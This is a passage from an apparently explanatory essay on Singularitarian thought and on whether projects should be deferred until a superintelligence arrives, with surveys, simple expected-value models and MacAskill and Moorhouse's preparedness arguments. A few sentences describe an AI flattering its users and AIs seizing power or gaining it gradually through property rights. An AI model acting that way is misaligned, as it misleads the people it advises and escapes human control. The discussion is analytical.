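Yudkowsky applied the same distrust within his own movement. Under the Principle of Independence, the Singularity is a personal goal, and if every other Singularitarian died in an accident, the last one would carry on alone. In his example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out his plan, and Bob hires Carol, who has the skill, to write an AI. Yudkowsky said that none of them owes the others gratitude or obedience, because each is using the others to reach a goal of their own. He admitted that the principle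 was controversial and might reflect his personal philosophy. It also leaves open who should decide if Alice and Bob, despite having the same goal, disagree about how to spend the million.

The Principle of Nonsuppression is the most surprising of the set because it applied even to nanotechnology, the invention Yudkowsky feared most. He gave four reasons for this.

His pragmatic reason was that a ban would only change who develops the technology. If the Western democracies stopped work on nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. He compared this to the Second World War, when refusing to develop nuclear weapons could have let Hitler win. He did support efforts to stop dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from spreading once they exist.

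He based another reason on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. For every transhumanist who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably another who feels the reverse. If they sabotage each other, neither gets what they want, and less thoughtful people end up in charge of both technologies.

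The comparison works only if both sides would rather see both technologies go ahead than see both fail. Yudkowsky says that "hate" here means believing that a technology will destroy the world. Someone who believes this about AI has little to gain from a truce that lets AI research continue, even if the truce protects her own favourite technology from attack. The remaining reason, that sabotage would put worse people in charge, is pragmatic.

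His ethical reason was that people should doubt their own judgment. He argued that the end does not justify the means because so often the end never arrives or turns out to be worthless. He wrote that suppressing technologies to guide the future was like steering a car by shooting out the tyres. Evolved emotions make humans unreliable judges of which technologies other people should be allowed to develop. He also could not rule out that AI would need hardware from nanotechnology research.

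Finally, he thought that technophobia spreads, and that a campaign to make Congress regulate nanotechnology would teach politicians to regulate AI, brain implants and everything else Singularitarians cared about. He compared it to dropping a match in a fireworks factory, and he considered public panic about the future the greatest danger.

The principle allowed Singularitarians to defend themselves by directly opposing a project that deliberately moved against them. They could always compete with a technology or try to persuade its developers to stop, since only coercion counted as suppression. Yudkowsky later abandoned the principle in the case of AI.

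Most transhumanists opposed bans without going this far. Max More wanted people to develop powerful technologies carefully, though he would not let caution stop them. The Declaration calls for a social order in which people can carry out responsible decisions, and Bostrom wants a stronger international rule of law and firm action against weapons of mass destruction. In the Association's 2005 survey, 94 per cent of respondents agreed that people have a better chance of turning new technology to their advantage by embracing it than by trying to ban it. That view is also common among technoprogressives, transhumanists of the democratic left who want the public to govern technology and share its benefits. *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (Hughes, 2017) lists almost the same statement among fourteen that best identify them. The list also includes government medical insurance for everyone,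 so people can oppose bans on technology without opposing government.

### Surveys of members

The World Transhumanist Association's surveys of 2004 and 2005 drew more than 1,100 responses. According to Hughes, 92 per cent thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 80 per cent thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer. He also reports that 78 per cent would consider uploading if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person. None of the ten statements with the most agreement mentions the Singularity. Hughes reported these ten because members agreed on them, so they tell us little about what members disagreed about.

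The Association came closer to the subject in a survey it released in January 2008. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, reports that almost a third of respondents expected emerging technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds is a critic of the movement and gives no sample size. He took "cataclysmic" to mean harmful, and some respondents may have done so too. The statement also does not mention greater-than-human intelligence, so a person who expected a nanotechnology war and no Singularity could have agreed with it.

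The Terasem Movement funded an online poll of transhumanists in July 2012, which received 818 responses and found a larger share expecting a Singularity. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reported that 56.5 per cent predicted accelerating progress and then a Singularity within 50 to 100 years, while 25.8 per cent expected slow progress. Radical life extension was a top ambition for 80.4 per cent, and brain enhancement for 85.1 per cent. The longer period and milder wording probably explain some of the difference from the 2008 result. The organisers also found many respondents through the social media accounts of a few well-connected futurists, and one website editor refused to link to the poll because of concerns about privacy and its methods.

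The most direct evidence comes from a 2013 reader survey by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Hughes helped to lead, which drew more than 400 responses. Hughes (2013) reports in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* that almost half of respondents supported both movements to some extent, a quarter supported transhumanism but not Singularitarianism, and a third supported neither. These groups account for nearly everyone, so hardly anybody can have supported Singularitarianism alone. But a third of the transhumanists were hostile or indifferent to Singularitarianism, which counts against critics who treat the two as one ideology.

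Hughes admitted that he did not know exactly what the supporters meant by the Singularity. Only 52 per cent of them expected abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31 per cent of the other respondents.

Surveys of LessWrong readers provide imperfect evidence about Singularitarians, because many people read the site without being Singularitarians. They contain better figures on cryonics than on transhumanism. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, 47 of 2,565 respondents had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork. That is less than 2 per cent, but only about 2,500 people in the world had signed up, so a random sample of the world's population of the same size would almost certainly have contained none. But of the 1,766 respondents who answered a question about their frustrations with the site, 14 per cent named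 its interest in cryonics.

Readers who signed up for cryonics were not necessarily confident it would work. In the 2014 survey, respondents most often put the chance that an average person frozen today would be revived at 10 per cent, assuming no catastrophe destroyed civilisation first, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*. *LessWrong and cryonics* reports that two years earlier, a sixth of the site's veteran users had signed up and none of the newcomers had, yet the veterans gave cryonics a lower chance of success than the newcomers did. Perhaps the veterans had come to think that even a small chance of revival was worth paying for.

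The Cryonics Society describes a similar overlap. In a survey of cryonicists, large fractions also called themselves transhumanists or rationalists. Respondents celebrated technology in general but ranked advanced AI and the Singularity among their most feared threats, well above economic collapse.

Nobody seems to have surveyed the early Singularitarians on Yudkowsky's first mailing list or SL4, so the claim that most of them were also transhumanists depends on what they wrote and the groups they belonged to. The later surveys all relied on volunteers, and the questions differed too much from one survey to the next to show whether belief in a Singularity has risen or fallen among transhumanists.

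## Why might a project be better left until after the Singularity?

Someone who puts off a project because a Singularity is coming relies on four premises:

1. A superintelligence will probably arrive soon enough to matter to the project.
2. It will do the work faster or better than people can do it now.
3. The delay costs little.
4. The effort has a better use today, in making the Singularity happen or making it go well.

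This list is a reconstruction. Early Singularitarians asserted each premise at some point, but none of the movement's founding documents combines them into an argument. Bostrom published a more careful version of the argument in 2014 and applied it mainly to pure mathematics and philosophy.

### Early statements of the idea

The idea appeared on the Extropians' mailing list before the Singularitarian movement existed. In *Interim purpose*, Yudkowsky (1996) shared a letter from a reader named Tim Freeman. Both men thought a story about the future made no sense if someone had a hand repaired after a car ran over it, when the story's other technology would have made cars, hands and biological people obsolete. If they were right, a surgeon who works on hand repairs for that future is solving a problem nobody will have. But Freeman did not accept that reaching the Singularity as soon as possible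 should be the goal in the meantime.

A few weeks later Yudkowsky told the Extropians that reviving cryonics patients was "a job for the Powers (or even merely smarter humans), not for us". "Powers" is Vinge's word for superintelligences. Yudkowsky said his own job was to concentrate on short-term, practical things, such as the current prospects for raising human intelligence. This is a clear case of deferral, but of only one project, which was out of reach in 1996 anyway.

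*The Plan to Singularity* separates money that a foundation has tied to one purpose from money that the Singularity Institute can spend freely, and reserves the unrestricted money for work that directly advances the Singularity. Yudkowsky wrote that he would very much like to build an AI that taught children real mathematics, though "in my capacity as a human rather than as a Singularitarian". He meant to build it eventually, but would build it first only if he could not raise money for general AI. He also advised readers not to get sidetracked into problems of sociology or politics, however indignant they felt.

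A rule like this is weaker than the deferral claim. You can put the Singularity first only because you think it matters most, without expecting a superintelligence to finish everything else. In the Plan, Yudkowsky's main reason for hurrying was that nanotechnology might kill everyone. He came closer to the deferral claim in the Principles, where he wrote that he could look any cancer patient "squarely in the eye" because he was working to end all such evils permanently. Since he was not doing cancer research, the remark makes sense only if work on the Singularity also counts as work on cancer.

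Members argued about the last premise when Yudkowsky announced his Singularitarian list in April 1999. Lyle Burkhead asked why he should spend time and money on something that was going to happen anyway. He thought it made more sense to work on things that depended on what he did. Dan Clemmensen replied that the timing of the Singularity wasn't fixed, even though he considered it inevitable. He said it would do little for people who died before it, and that a war or a plague might come first.

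Burkhead had found a tension in the argument. The surer you are that a superintelligence is coming, the safer it is to leave your project to it, but the less your help is needed to bring it about. Clemmensen's answer works if extra effort can change the date by a useful amount. Singularitarians found another answer after 2001, when they began to worry about whether the superintelligence would be friendly. Even if it was certain to arrive, people might still be able to influence its goals.

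### Bostrom and the Fields Medal

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) ends with a chapter on what people should do before a superintelligence exists. In its opening, Bostrom repeats a friend's joke that winning the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that a person was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014) quotes this opening at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, expecting it to anger many of his colleagues.

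Bostrom calls the joke harsh but thinks it contains some truth. He says a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. Its value is therefore the value of having the information sooner, which can be much less than the value of the information itself. If someone else would have proved the theorem two years later, the medallist's contribution was to make it known two years sooner.

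Getting an answer two years earlier can matter a great deal. Bostrom says this is most plausible when people use the answer immediately, either for a practical purpose or as a basis for more theory. If its only use is more theory, the earlier date matters only when that further work is itself important and urgent. He would also compare the gain with what the same person could have achieved on another problem.

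He then applies this to the oldest questions in philosophy. He accepts that some of them are worth answering for their own sake, and that the world would be less glorious if nobody studied metaphysics or cosmology. But a superintelligence or moderately enhanced humans would be much better at answering them. He therefore recommends "deferred gratification". Thinkers could leave some of these questions to "our hopefully more competent successors" and work for now on making it more likely that such successors will exist.

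Bostrom's proposal is modest. In a footnote, he suggests that "at the margin" some of the best minds might move to theoretical problems where an earlier answer makes a difference. He doesn't want everyone to stop doing pure mathematics or philosophy, which he says are no more wasteful than much else in academic life. Replying to a reader, Haggstrom says he takes Bostrom to want more researchers studying how to keep a superintelligence under control, not a general expansion of AI research. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a summary written for an online reading group, the chapter also recommends looking for ideas that could overturn current plans and building up a group of capable supporters and donors.

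Bostrom's version differs from the early Singularitarian one in two ways. He limits it to questions whose answers can wait, and the better use he has in mind is making the Singularity go well.

### How many years does the effort gain?

Bostrom's idea leads to a simple calculation. Suppose a project will finish in year *b* if nobody makes an extra effort now, and in year *a* if somebody does. Suppose also that a Singularity comes in year *S* and goes well, and that the superintelligence delivers the same result after a lag of *d* years. People will then have the result by year *S* + *d* at the latest, so the number of years the effort gains is

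min(*b*, *S* + *d*) − min(*a*, *S* + *d*),

where "min" means the earlier of the two dates. If no Singularity comes, the effort gains *b* − *a* years. If a Singularity comes and is a catastrophe, people can enjoy the result only until year *S*, and the gain is min(*b*, *S*) − min(*a*, *S*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the Singularity comes in year 10, with a lag of 2 years, and that the chances are 0.6 for a good outcome, 0.3 for no Singularity and 0.1 for a catastrophe. Suppose also that effort moves the completion of a slow project from year 30 to year 25, and that of a fast project from year 15 to year 8.

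| Outcome | Probability | Years gained, slow project | Years gained, fast project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Singularity | 0.6 | 0 | 4 |
| No Singularity | 0.3 | 5 | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected gain | | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Without the prospect of a Singularity, the slow project would gain 5 years and the fast one 7. That prospect cuts the slow project's gain by 70 per cent, to 1.5 years, and the fast project's by about a third, to just under 5. The slow project still has some value because the Singularity may not come, and it would be the better choice if a year of having its result were worth more than about three times as much as a year of having the other's.

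Nobody knows *S*, and using an average date undervalues slow projects and overvalues fast ones. Suppose the Singularity is equally likely to come in year 10 or year 30, with the same chances of going well, failing to happen or ending in catastrophe. The slow project now gains 3.25 years on average and the fast one 5.85, whereas using the average date, year 20, would give 1.5 and 7.

For any forecast, each year between *a* and *b* counts at the probability that, by then, no superintelligence has delivered the result and no catastrophe has occurred. In the original example, the years from 8 to 10 count in full. The years from 10 to 12 count at 0.9, because only the catastrophe could have ended the benefit by then, and the years from 12 to 15 count at 0.3. The total is 2 + 1.8 + 0.9, which is 4.7 again.

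Even if extra effort doesn't speed up a project, it never delays the result, so on these assumptions waiting cannot save time on the project itself. Waiting can only free the effort for something else, and the last premise has to establish that this other use is worth more.

### Waiting for faster computers and faster ships

People who wait sometimes finish sooner. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, December 1999) works out one such case for astronomers who run long calculations. The paper is partly a joke (according to a footnote, it took two days to write), but the mathematics is sound.

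They assume that the computing power you can buy for a given price doubles every 18 months, and that you have the money to buy one computer. If a job would take *N* months on today's machine and you wait *s* months before buying, it will finish after

*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months.

If computers double in speed every 18 months, waiting a month to start a long calculation at first shortens it by more than a month. The reduction shrinks as computers improve, and falls to exactly one month when the calculation would take 18/ln 2, or about 26, months on the newest machine. The best policy is therefore to start at once if the calculation would take less than 26 months, and otherwise to wait until it would take 26.

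For example, a job that would take 41.2 months if started immediately is best delayed by a year. The astronomers can then buy a new computer and finish 26 months later, about three months sooner overall. The time saved is much greater for longer jobs. By the same formula, a ten-year calculation is best delayed by about 40 months and would finish after five and a half years, including the wait.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, studied the same problem for spaceships. If ships keep getting faster, any crew that leaves now can expect a later crew to overtake it. A. E. van Vogt had already used the idea in his 1944 story "Far Centaurus", in which travellers reach Alpha Centauri after 500 years and find that people who left later have already settled there. Kennedy calls the problem an "incentive trap", because a civilisation that always expects a faster ship may never send one.

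Kennedy (2013) found in *The Wait Calculation* that, at a steady rate of growth, there is one departure date that lets a crew arrive before anyone who leaves earlier or later. According to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), he estimated that a crew bound for Barnard's Star, six light years away, should leave in about 635 years and would travel for 145 years, assuming growth of 1.4 per cent a year.

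The answer depends heavily on how fast travel speeds grow. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, gives Kennedy's total as 712 years and thinks Kennedy assumed far too slow a growth rate. He finds that top speeds grew by 4.72 per cent a year, doubling every 15 years, from a steam locomotive in 1804 to the space probe Voyager 1 in 2015. If that growth continued, there would be no point in waiting once a journey took less than about 22 years. A journey that would take 100 years today would be best left for 33 years, and the travellers would arrive 55 years from now. Heller doesn't claim that the growth will continue.

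These models partly support the deferral claim by proving that putting off a hard job can be rational. But they describe projects that cannot use better technology once they have begun. An astronomer who has spent her whole budget on an old computer cannot speed it up halfway through, and a ship that has left cannot get a better engine. Most research can benefit from new tools partway through. If biologists have understood half of a disease when a superintelligence arrives, they can hand over what they know, and their data may help it finish sooner.

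The deferral claim also depends on a single breakthrough, whereas Gottbrath and Kennedy assume steady growth that anyone can check against the past. In his closing paragraph, which the website Centauri Dreams quotes, Kennedy argues that voyagers would be mistaken to delay in the hope of a breakthrough. Overall growth, he reasons, is the sum of many connected sectors, so a discovery in one of them is unlikely to change the total suddenly.

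According to Good's intelligence explosion argument, AI is the exception. Unlike a better rocket engine, which improves rockets, a better AI researcher improves engines, medicines and the design of the next researcher. If you accept this argument, Kennedy's warning doesn't apply to AI. But if you think slower work, such as manufacturing and clinical trials, will hold AI back, the warning does apply, and the growth models are a better guide to when to start.

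### Can anyone rely on the date?

The early Singularitarians were very sure of their dates. In October 2001 Yudkowsky predicted a Singularity between 2005 and 2025, even without an organised effort to bring it about. He called a forecast of 2050 "absurd" unless a nuclear war or a mass revolt against technology intervened, and said so publicly to expose himself to "the test of fire". With the same exceptions, he thought it "pretty silly" to plan for anything after 2030.

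Yudkowsky applied this to other people's work as well. When the writer Stewart Brand was planning a giant clock meant to run for ten thousand years, Yudkowsky asked whether a clock was the only gift people could give to future generations, and suggested that Brand think about the Singularity instead. Yudkowsky was planning to create something eternal himself, and accepted that he might have to finish it by 2008.

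No superintelligence existed by the end of 2025. Anyone who put off a ten-year project in 2001 because of this forecast has since had more than twice the time needed to finish it.

People have also made the mistake of deferring work too readily. In a 2015 interview that *Superintelligence 29* reproduces, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The danger, he said, might be hundreds or thousands of years away. AI has since advanced much faster than the comparison suggested. Ng thought safety work would be more productive later, when people knew what dangerous AI looked like. One member of the reading group replied that the moment when such work becomes possible may be hard to recognise, and may come too late to help.

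That member also suggested, as a compromise, that researchers who think it is too early to work on a problem could say in advance what would change their minds, such as an AI passing a certain test, or experts expecting human-level AI within a given number of years. Similarly, people who defer projects could name a date or sign at which they would go back to work if the Singularity had not come.

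A project's result would still come some time after the Singularity, however. In the Plan, Yudkowsky guessed that a superintelligence with a few laboratory instruments could develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most, though he admitted he was no expert. That guess makes *d* in the formula almost zero. But most projects involve more than thinking. A trial has to follow patients for years to see whether a treatment lasts, and no probe can reach Alpha Centauri in less than 4.3 years, because nothing travels faster than light.

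If *d* is 20 years instead of 2 in the illustrative example, the expected gain rises from 1.5 years to 4.5 for the slow project and from 4.7 to 6.5 for the fast one. Leaving a project to a superintelligence can therefore be a mistake even if the superintelligence does arrive in ten years.

### What does waiting cost?

Waiting does the most obvious harm in medicine, because people die in the meantime. In July 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians not to worry much about this, because everyone under forty "essentially" had a "cast-iron guarantee" that they would not die of old age. Another member replied that he really did not see it. People who were 39 that summer are now about 64, and the guarantee still depends on a technology that doesn't exist.

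Bostrom avoids this difficulty by choosing examples where nobody is waiting for the answer, but it can be hard to know which those are. A reader commenting on Haggstrom's post pointed out that Google's early search engine relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result in pure mathematics about a hundred years old. He thought the world would have lost nothing if mathematicians had found it fifty years later, but would have lost something if they had taken another two hundred. Centuries passed before a theorem of Fermat's became useful in cryptography. The reader asked who could possibly work out in advance which results the world needs now and which can wait.

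Haggstrom agreed that this is extremely difficult but did not think it settled the matter, because researchers regularly have to choose between problems as best they can without knowing what will turn out to be useful. That seems right, and the examples may even support Bostrom, since a theorem that goes unused for a century could have been proved decades later without harm. The examples count against him only where a long chain of later work depends on the result, because a delay in the result can then delay all of that work.

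Haggstrom also considers the idea that the value of mathematics might lie in the process of discovery, and in ordinary human beings doing it. If so, a superintelligence that proved all the theorems would leave mathematicians with nothing worthwhile to do, and some of that value would be lost for good. He finds the idea arbitrary, and adds that it would hardly persuade taxpayers, since almost the only people who enjoy a great proof are other mathematicians.

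He makes an exception for chess. Computers play better than any grandmaster, yet he gets much less pleasure from their games. He thinks people might feel the same about music and novels. This is a good reason to keep doing such things, but not to hurry, because people could still play chess and write novels after a Singularity that went well.

### Is there a better use for the effort?

In the illustrative example, the case for waiting depends heavily on what else the people working on the slow project could do. Suppose they could instead bring the Singularity forward from year 10 to year 9. If the Singularity goes well, the project's result arrives a year earlier. That is an expected gain of 0.6 years, less than the 1.5 years they would gain by carrying on. But every other project waiting for the superintelligence gains the same year, so with three similar projects waiting, hastening the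 Singularity gains more in total, although it also brings forward the possible catastrophe.

If the group could make the Singularity safer, it might move one percentage point of probability from catastrophe to a good outcome. If the project's result would benefit people until year 1000, they would get 988 years of benefit with a good Singularity and none with a catastrophe. The one-point shift would then add almost ten expected years of benefit, for this project alone. To match the 1.5 years from direct work, the group would have to shift the probability by only about 0.15 of a percentage point.

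This is the strongest part of the case for deferral, but it depends on how much the group could shift the probability, which nobody can measure. If they could shift it by a hundredth of a percentage point, the gain would be only a tenth of a year, and considering that project alone, they would do better to carry on with it. The comparison then depends on how many other good things a catastrophe would destroy. Someone who thinks it would end human civilisation will count all of them, and will think even a very small shift is enough to justify deferral.

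The calculation also assumes that money and effort can move from one project to another. A donor can easily give to a different organisation, but a cancer biologist may be of little use in AI safety, and a philosopher who spends years retraining has given up the work he was good at. Yudkowsky allowed for this in the Plan, where he was willing for the Institute to support less important projects with grants it could not spend on anything else and with researchers who would not be interested in other areas. Similarly, nobody gains if a biologist who would never work on AI stops her research.

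### What happens if everyone waits?

Anyone who defers a project relies on other people to keep working. The astronomers in Gottbrath's example can go to the beach for a year because engineers are still building faster computers. If the engineers stopped work too, Moore's law would fail at once. The article *Simulations* (2012) uses the same calculation as Gottbrath's example to advise scientists on when not to run a simulation, and adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

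Astronomers can wait for faster computers without delaying their development, because a separate industry builds them. A superintelligence also depends on other people's work, but AI developers don't need every cancer biologist or rocket engineer. The greater danger is that people abandon their projects and the superintelligence never appears.

Haggstrom's puzzle about simultaneous discoveries concerns two groups that announced proofs of the same mathematical result, Parisi's conjecture, on the same day. Suppose that if neither group had worked on it, the proof would have come ten years later. By Bostrom's measure, each group's work was worthless, because the other group would have supplied the proof on the same day. Yet together they brought the proof forward by ten years.

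Each researcher on a project may correctly calculate that the others would finish at almost the same date without her, and leave. But if they all leave, the date *b* that each of them relied on no longer holds. The slow project, for example, would finish in year 30 without extra effort. If everyone abandons it, waits forty years for a Singularity that never comes, and then needs thirty years to do the work, the result arrives in year 70, forty years late. With a 0.3 chance of no Singularity, the expected loss is 12 years, eight times what one group's extra effort would have gained. The loss would be larger if the older researchers had died without training anyone.

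So deferring a project can be sound advice for one person but bad advice for a whole field. Bostrom's footnote avoids this problem because he wants only some of the best minds to move to other work and expects the rest to carry on. There were too few early Singularitarians for their absence to noticeably affect any field of science.

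## Which projects can wait, and which cannot?

A project can wait for a superintelligence only if people will still have the chance to do it afterwards. Mathematicians who leave a theorem unproved lose little but time, because it will still be true in 2060. But if two rival governments put off a treaty, one of them may no longer have any reason to sign.

The most careful attempt to sort projects this way is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought. It rejects what it calls the "all or nothing" view, that everything depends on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. On this view, if alignment fails, the AI takes over and no other preparation matters. If alignment succeeds, the AI can solve the remaining problems, so nobody needs to work on them now. The view is close to the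 deferral claim after 2001, when Friendliness became the one problem that could not wait.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many projects can wait. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand will make a difference only in the years before that happens. The slow project's gain shrank in the earlier example for the same reason.

They object because AI would speed up some things much more than others. They think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, with the largest gains in fields like mathematics, where reasoning and simulation are enough. Particle physics would gain less because it needs slow and expensive experiments. Human deliberation is even harder to speed up. They calculate that if the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, President Kennedy would have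 had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Problems that arrive before the help

Some dangers need only moderately capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI may become able to disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to govern that disruption competently. A small group might also use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to come earlier than the risk of AI seizing power for itself, because a takeover would be easier for an AI with the help of willing people who already had some power.

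A superintelligence built later could not simply restore the old balance of power, since the group would control it. Solving alignment wouldn't help either, because an AI that reliably did what its owners wanted would make them harder to remove.

Other problems will probably arrive late. MacAskill and Moorhouse include nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences among these. They see limited value in preparing for either now, though they want at least a few people to develop expertise. In 2000, however, Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology would come before AI. Deciding whether a problem can wait therefore requires forecasting which technology will come first, and such forecasts have changed a great deal in 25 years.

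### Chances that disappear

A problem that arises late may still need early work. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons, including that early decisions set precedents. The norms governments are now working out for autonomous weapons could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last important one has lasted nearly sixty years with almost no change, so diplomats thinking about asteroid mining could end up writing the rules for settling other solar systems.

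Negotiating a treaty before an intelligence explosion may be worthwhile even if the treaty has only a modest chance of surviving, as long as it is easy to negotiate now and would be impossible to negotiate later. Its survival is uncertain because a precedent matters only if powerful states continue to respect it, and an intelligence explosion might give one state the means to ignore every treaty it has signed.

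Some work also takes years, however clever the advisers are. States have to negotiate treaties and set up institutions, and officials have to learn enough to understand the advice they receive. Political terms usually last several years, and replacing a chief executive can take months. If the intelligence explosion is short, whoever is in office when it starts may still be there when it ends, so it matters whom voters and company boards choose before it begins.

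The most unusual of these reasons is that rivals in a race to build superintelligence don't know who will win. They are in a similar position to the people in a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who choose society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it.

Suppose two states are equally likely to win and the winner takes everything. Let *v*(*x*) be the value a state places on controlling a share *x* of the world's resources, with *v*(0) = 0. Racing is worth ½*v*(1) to each state on average, and agreeing to split everything equally is worth *v*(½). Both should agree if

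*v*(½) > ½*v*(1),

which holds whenever the first half of the resources is worth more to a state than the second half. That seems likely when even a small share would be an enormous fortune. Once one state has won, it is comparing *v*(½) with *v*(1), and it has nothing to gain by sharing.

The opportunity to agree on how to divide resources shrinks before the race is over. A state with a 90 per cent chance of winning might still accept a guaranteed 90 per cent share, but it could well refuse half.

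Enforcement is the harder problem, because a winner that would gain nothing by signing an agreement would also gain nothing by keeping one it had already signed. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very challenging, and they hope AI could help. If nobody finds a way to do this before the race ends, an early agreement will be worth little.

### Who gets the help, and when

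People who leave a project to a superintelligence rarely say who will have access to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as an open question. Only the leaders of a few AI companies might have access, or anyone might be able to download the system. If only a few people have access, a researcher who has deferred her project must hope that those people want it done.

Work done now can also help AI finish a project sooner. Collecting good data on a subject, or turning a vague problem into a well-defined question, makes it easier for an AI to take over the project, so the result arrives earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that gaining even a few months could be enormously useful in an intelligence explosion.

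Governments may be slow to use available AI advice. When the two were writing, British and American civil servants who worked on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful public models. Politicians often choose human advisers for their loyalty, and may choose AI advisers the same way. An AI that flatters its users would make this worse. The rules developers write now for their models' behavior could carry over to more powerful systems.

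### From pure mathematics to the values of an AI

Pure mathematics easily passes all these tests. People will still have the right to prove theorems if a rival builds a superintelligence, and few proofs are needed by a particular date. The main drawback of waiting is that it delays any work that depends on the result.

Most of metaphysics can wait for the same reason. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether numbers exist, and another fifty years would do no obvious harm. Consciousness is an exception. If developers can build a mind that suffers, people need at least a provisional view of which systems are conscious before companies run millions of copies of it. It therefore makes more sense to consider each philosophical question separately than to defer the whole subject, which is what Bostrom's remarks on metaphysics might suggest.

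The engineering of star travel can wait too. Heller's figures already supported waiting for faster ships, even without superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and propose that states agree that nobody may send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time, without wide approval. People could then use superintelligence to help decide how to govern settlement before it began. But waiting is safe only if states negotiate the agreement now, because otherwise one impatient group could launch a probe while everyone else waited.

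Rules for claiming resources inside the Solar System are more urgent, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to decide soon who may mine asteroids. They list several possible restrictions, from a ban on owning space resources to a requirement for United Nations approval. An agreement could also take effect only if an intelligence explosion had begun, or only once the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A government that does not believe in the Singularity could sign the agreement tied to an intelligence explosion and expect to give up almost nothing.

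The argument from precedent also has a drawback. If early rules last for sixty years, so do early mistakes, and the people writing the rules now know very little about what mining or settlement will involve. Temporary rules are the best answer, because they stop anyone from claiming everything first and leave open who should eventually own it.

The status of digital minds, meaning uploads or AIs that might be conscious, is a harder case. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the law gives such minds no protection by default and that almost nobody has thought through what protection they should have. They see a case for rights to own property and make contracts. They also discuss a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would have to cover copies, because otherwise a company could delete a mind that objected and start again from a saved version.

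They think the most important work now is research into which rights would be good for AIs, because the answers are so uncertain. They do not want to give AIs as many rights as possible. A right to own property, for example, could help AIs gain power gradually and legally, though it might also give them less reason to seize power by force. Waiting to do this research could do great harm, because a superintelligence that later discovered that AIs had suffered could not undo their suffering.

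The last case is the choice of the AI's values. Some safety researchers consider this secondary, since nobody can give an AI good values without knowing how to give it any particular values. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the point but argue that the choice still matters. For example, if an AI is instructed to obey both the United States Constitution and the President, its developers need to decide beforehand how sure it must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

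Yudkowsky once proposed leaving much of this choice to the AI as well. Under his "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown further together, and then act on that. Before the AI starts, however, somebody must still decide whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them. In 2012 one commenter on LessWrong objected that human preferences may be chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start lead to very different results. If so, the method chosen beforehand largely determines the answer, which leaves much less of the problem for the AI to settle.

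### Which safety problems can an AI solve?

AI safety researchers face the same question about their own work. One of the strategic questions Luke Muehlhauser listed in *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), when he ran the Singularity Institute, was which problems people need to solve and which they can leave to an AI. A commenter who worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, replied that people needed to survive until AI and then survive AI itself. He thought most trends were positive, so there would be little else to worry about. MacAskill and Moorhouse later rejected this all-or-nothing view.

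The same commenter also suggested that developers first build an "Oracle AI", which would answer questions without acting on the world, and ask it for help in designing a Friendly AI. He thought a direct approach was unlikely to produce Friendly AI in time, and that an oracle would at least allow experiments. Wei Dai, another member of the forum, replied that an oracle would be much closer to an unfriendly AI than to a friendly one. The designers would still have to solve ethics, he said, and he could not see how an oracle would help.

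The disagreement depends partly on how fast AI improves. The commenter accepted that an oracle would be of little use in a very fast takeoff, because there would be no time for experiments, or in a very slow one, because people would have moved on from oracles before AI became dangerous. He proposed it for the cases in between. Even there, anyone who relies on the oracle's advice must be able to check it or have some other reason to trust it. People can more safely leave a safety problem to AI if they can recognise a correct solution.

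Even a safety problem that people must solve themselves may be better left for a few years. The philosopher Toby Ord made this case in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on when to work on threats to human survival. He argued that people are "nearsighted" about time, so someone who spends a decade on one approach to safe AI may find that it was the wrong one, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

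Ord thought other kinds of work were more valuable if done early. Changing a movement's direction is easier before it has built up the wrong specialists. A person who learns a skill at 25 has longer to use it than one who learns it at 45. Ord estimated that an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has "serial depth", meaning that it has to go through many stages in order, as builders must finish one storey before starting the next. Adding researchers cannot make up for a late start on such work. Ord was less sure about serial depth than about the other factors.

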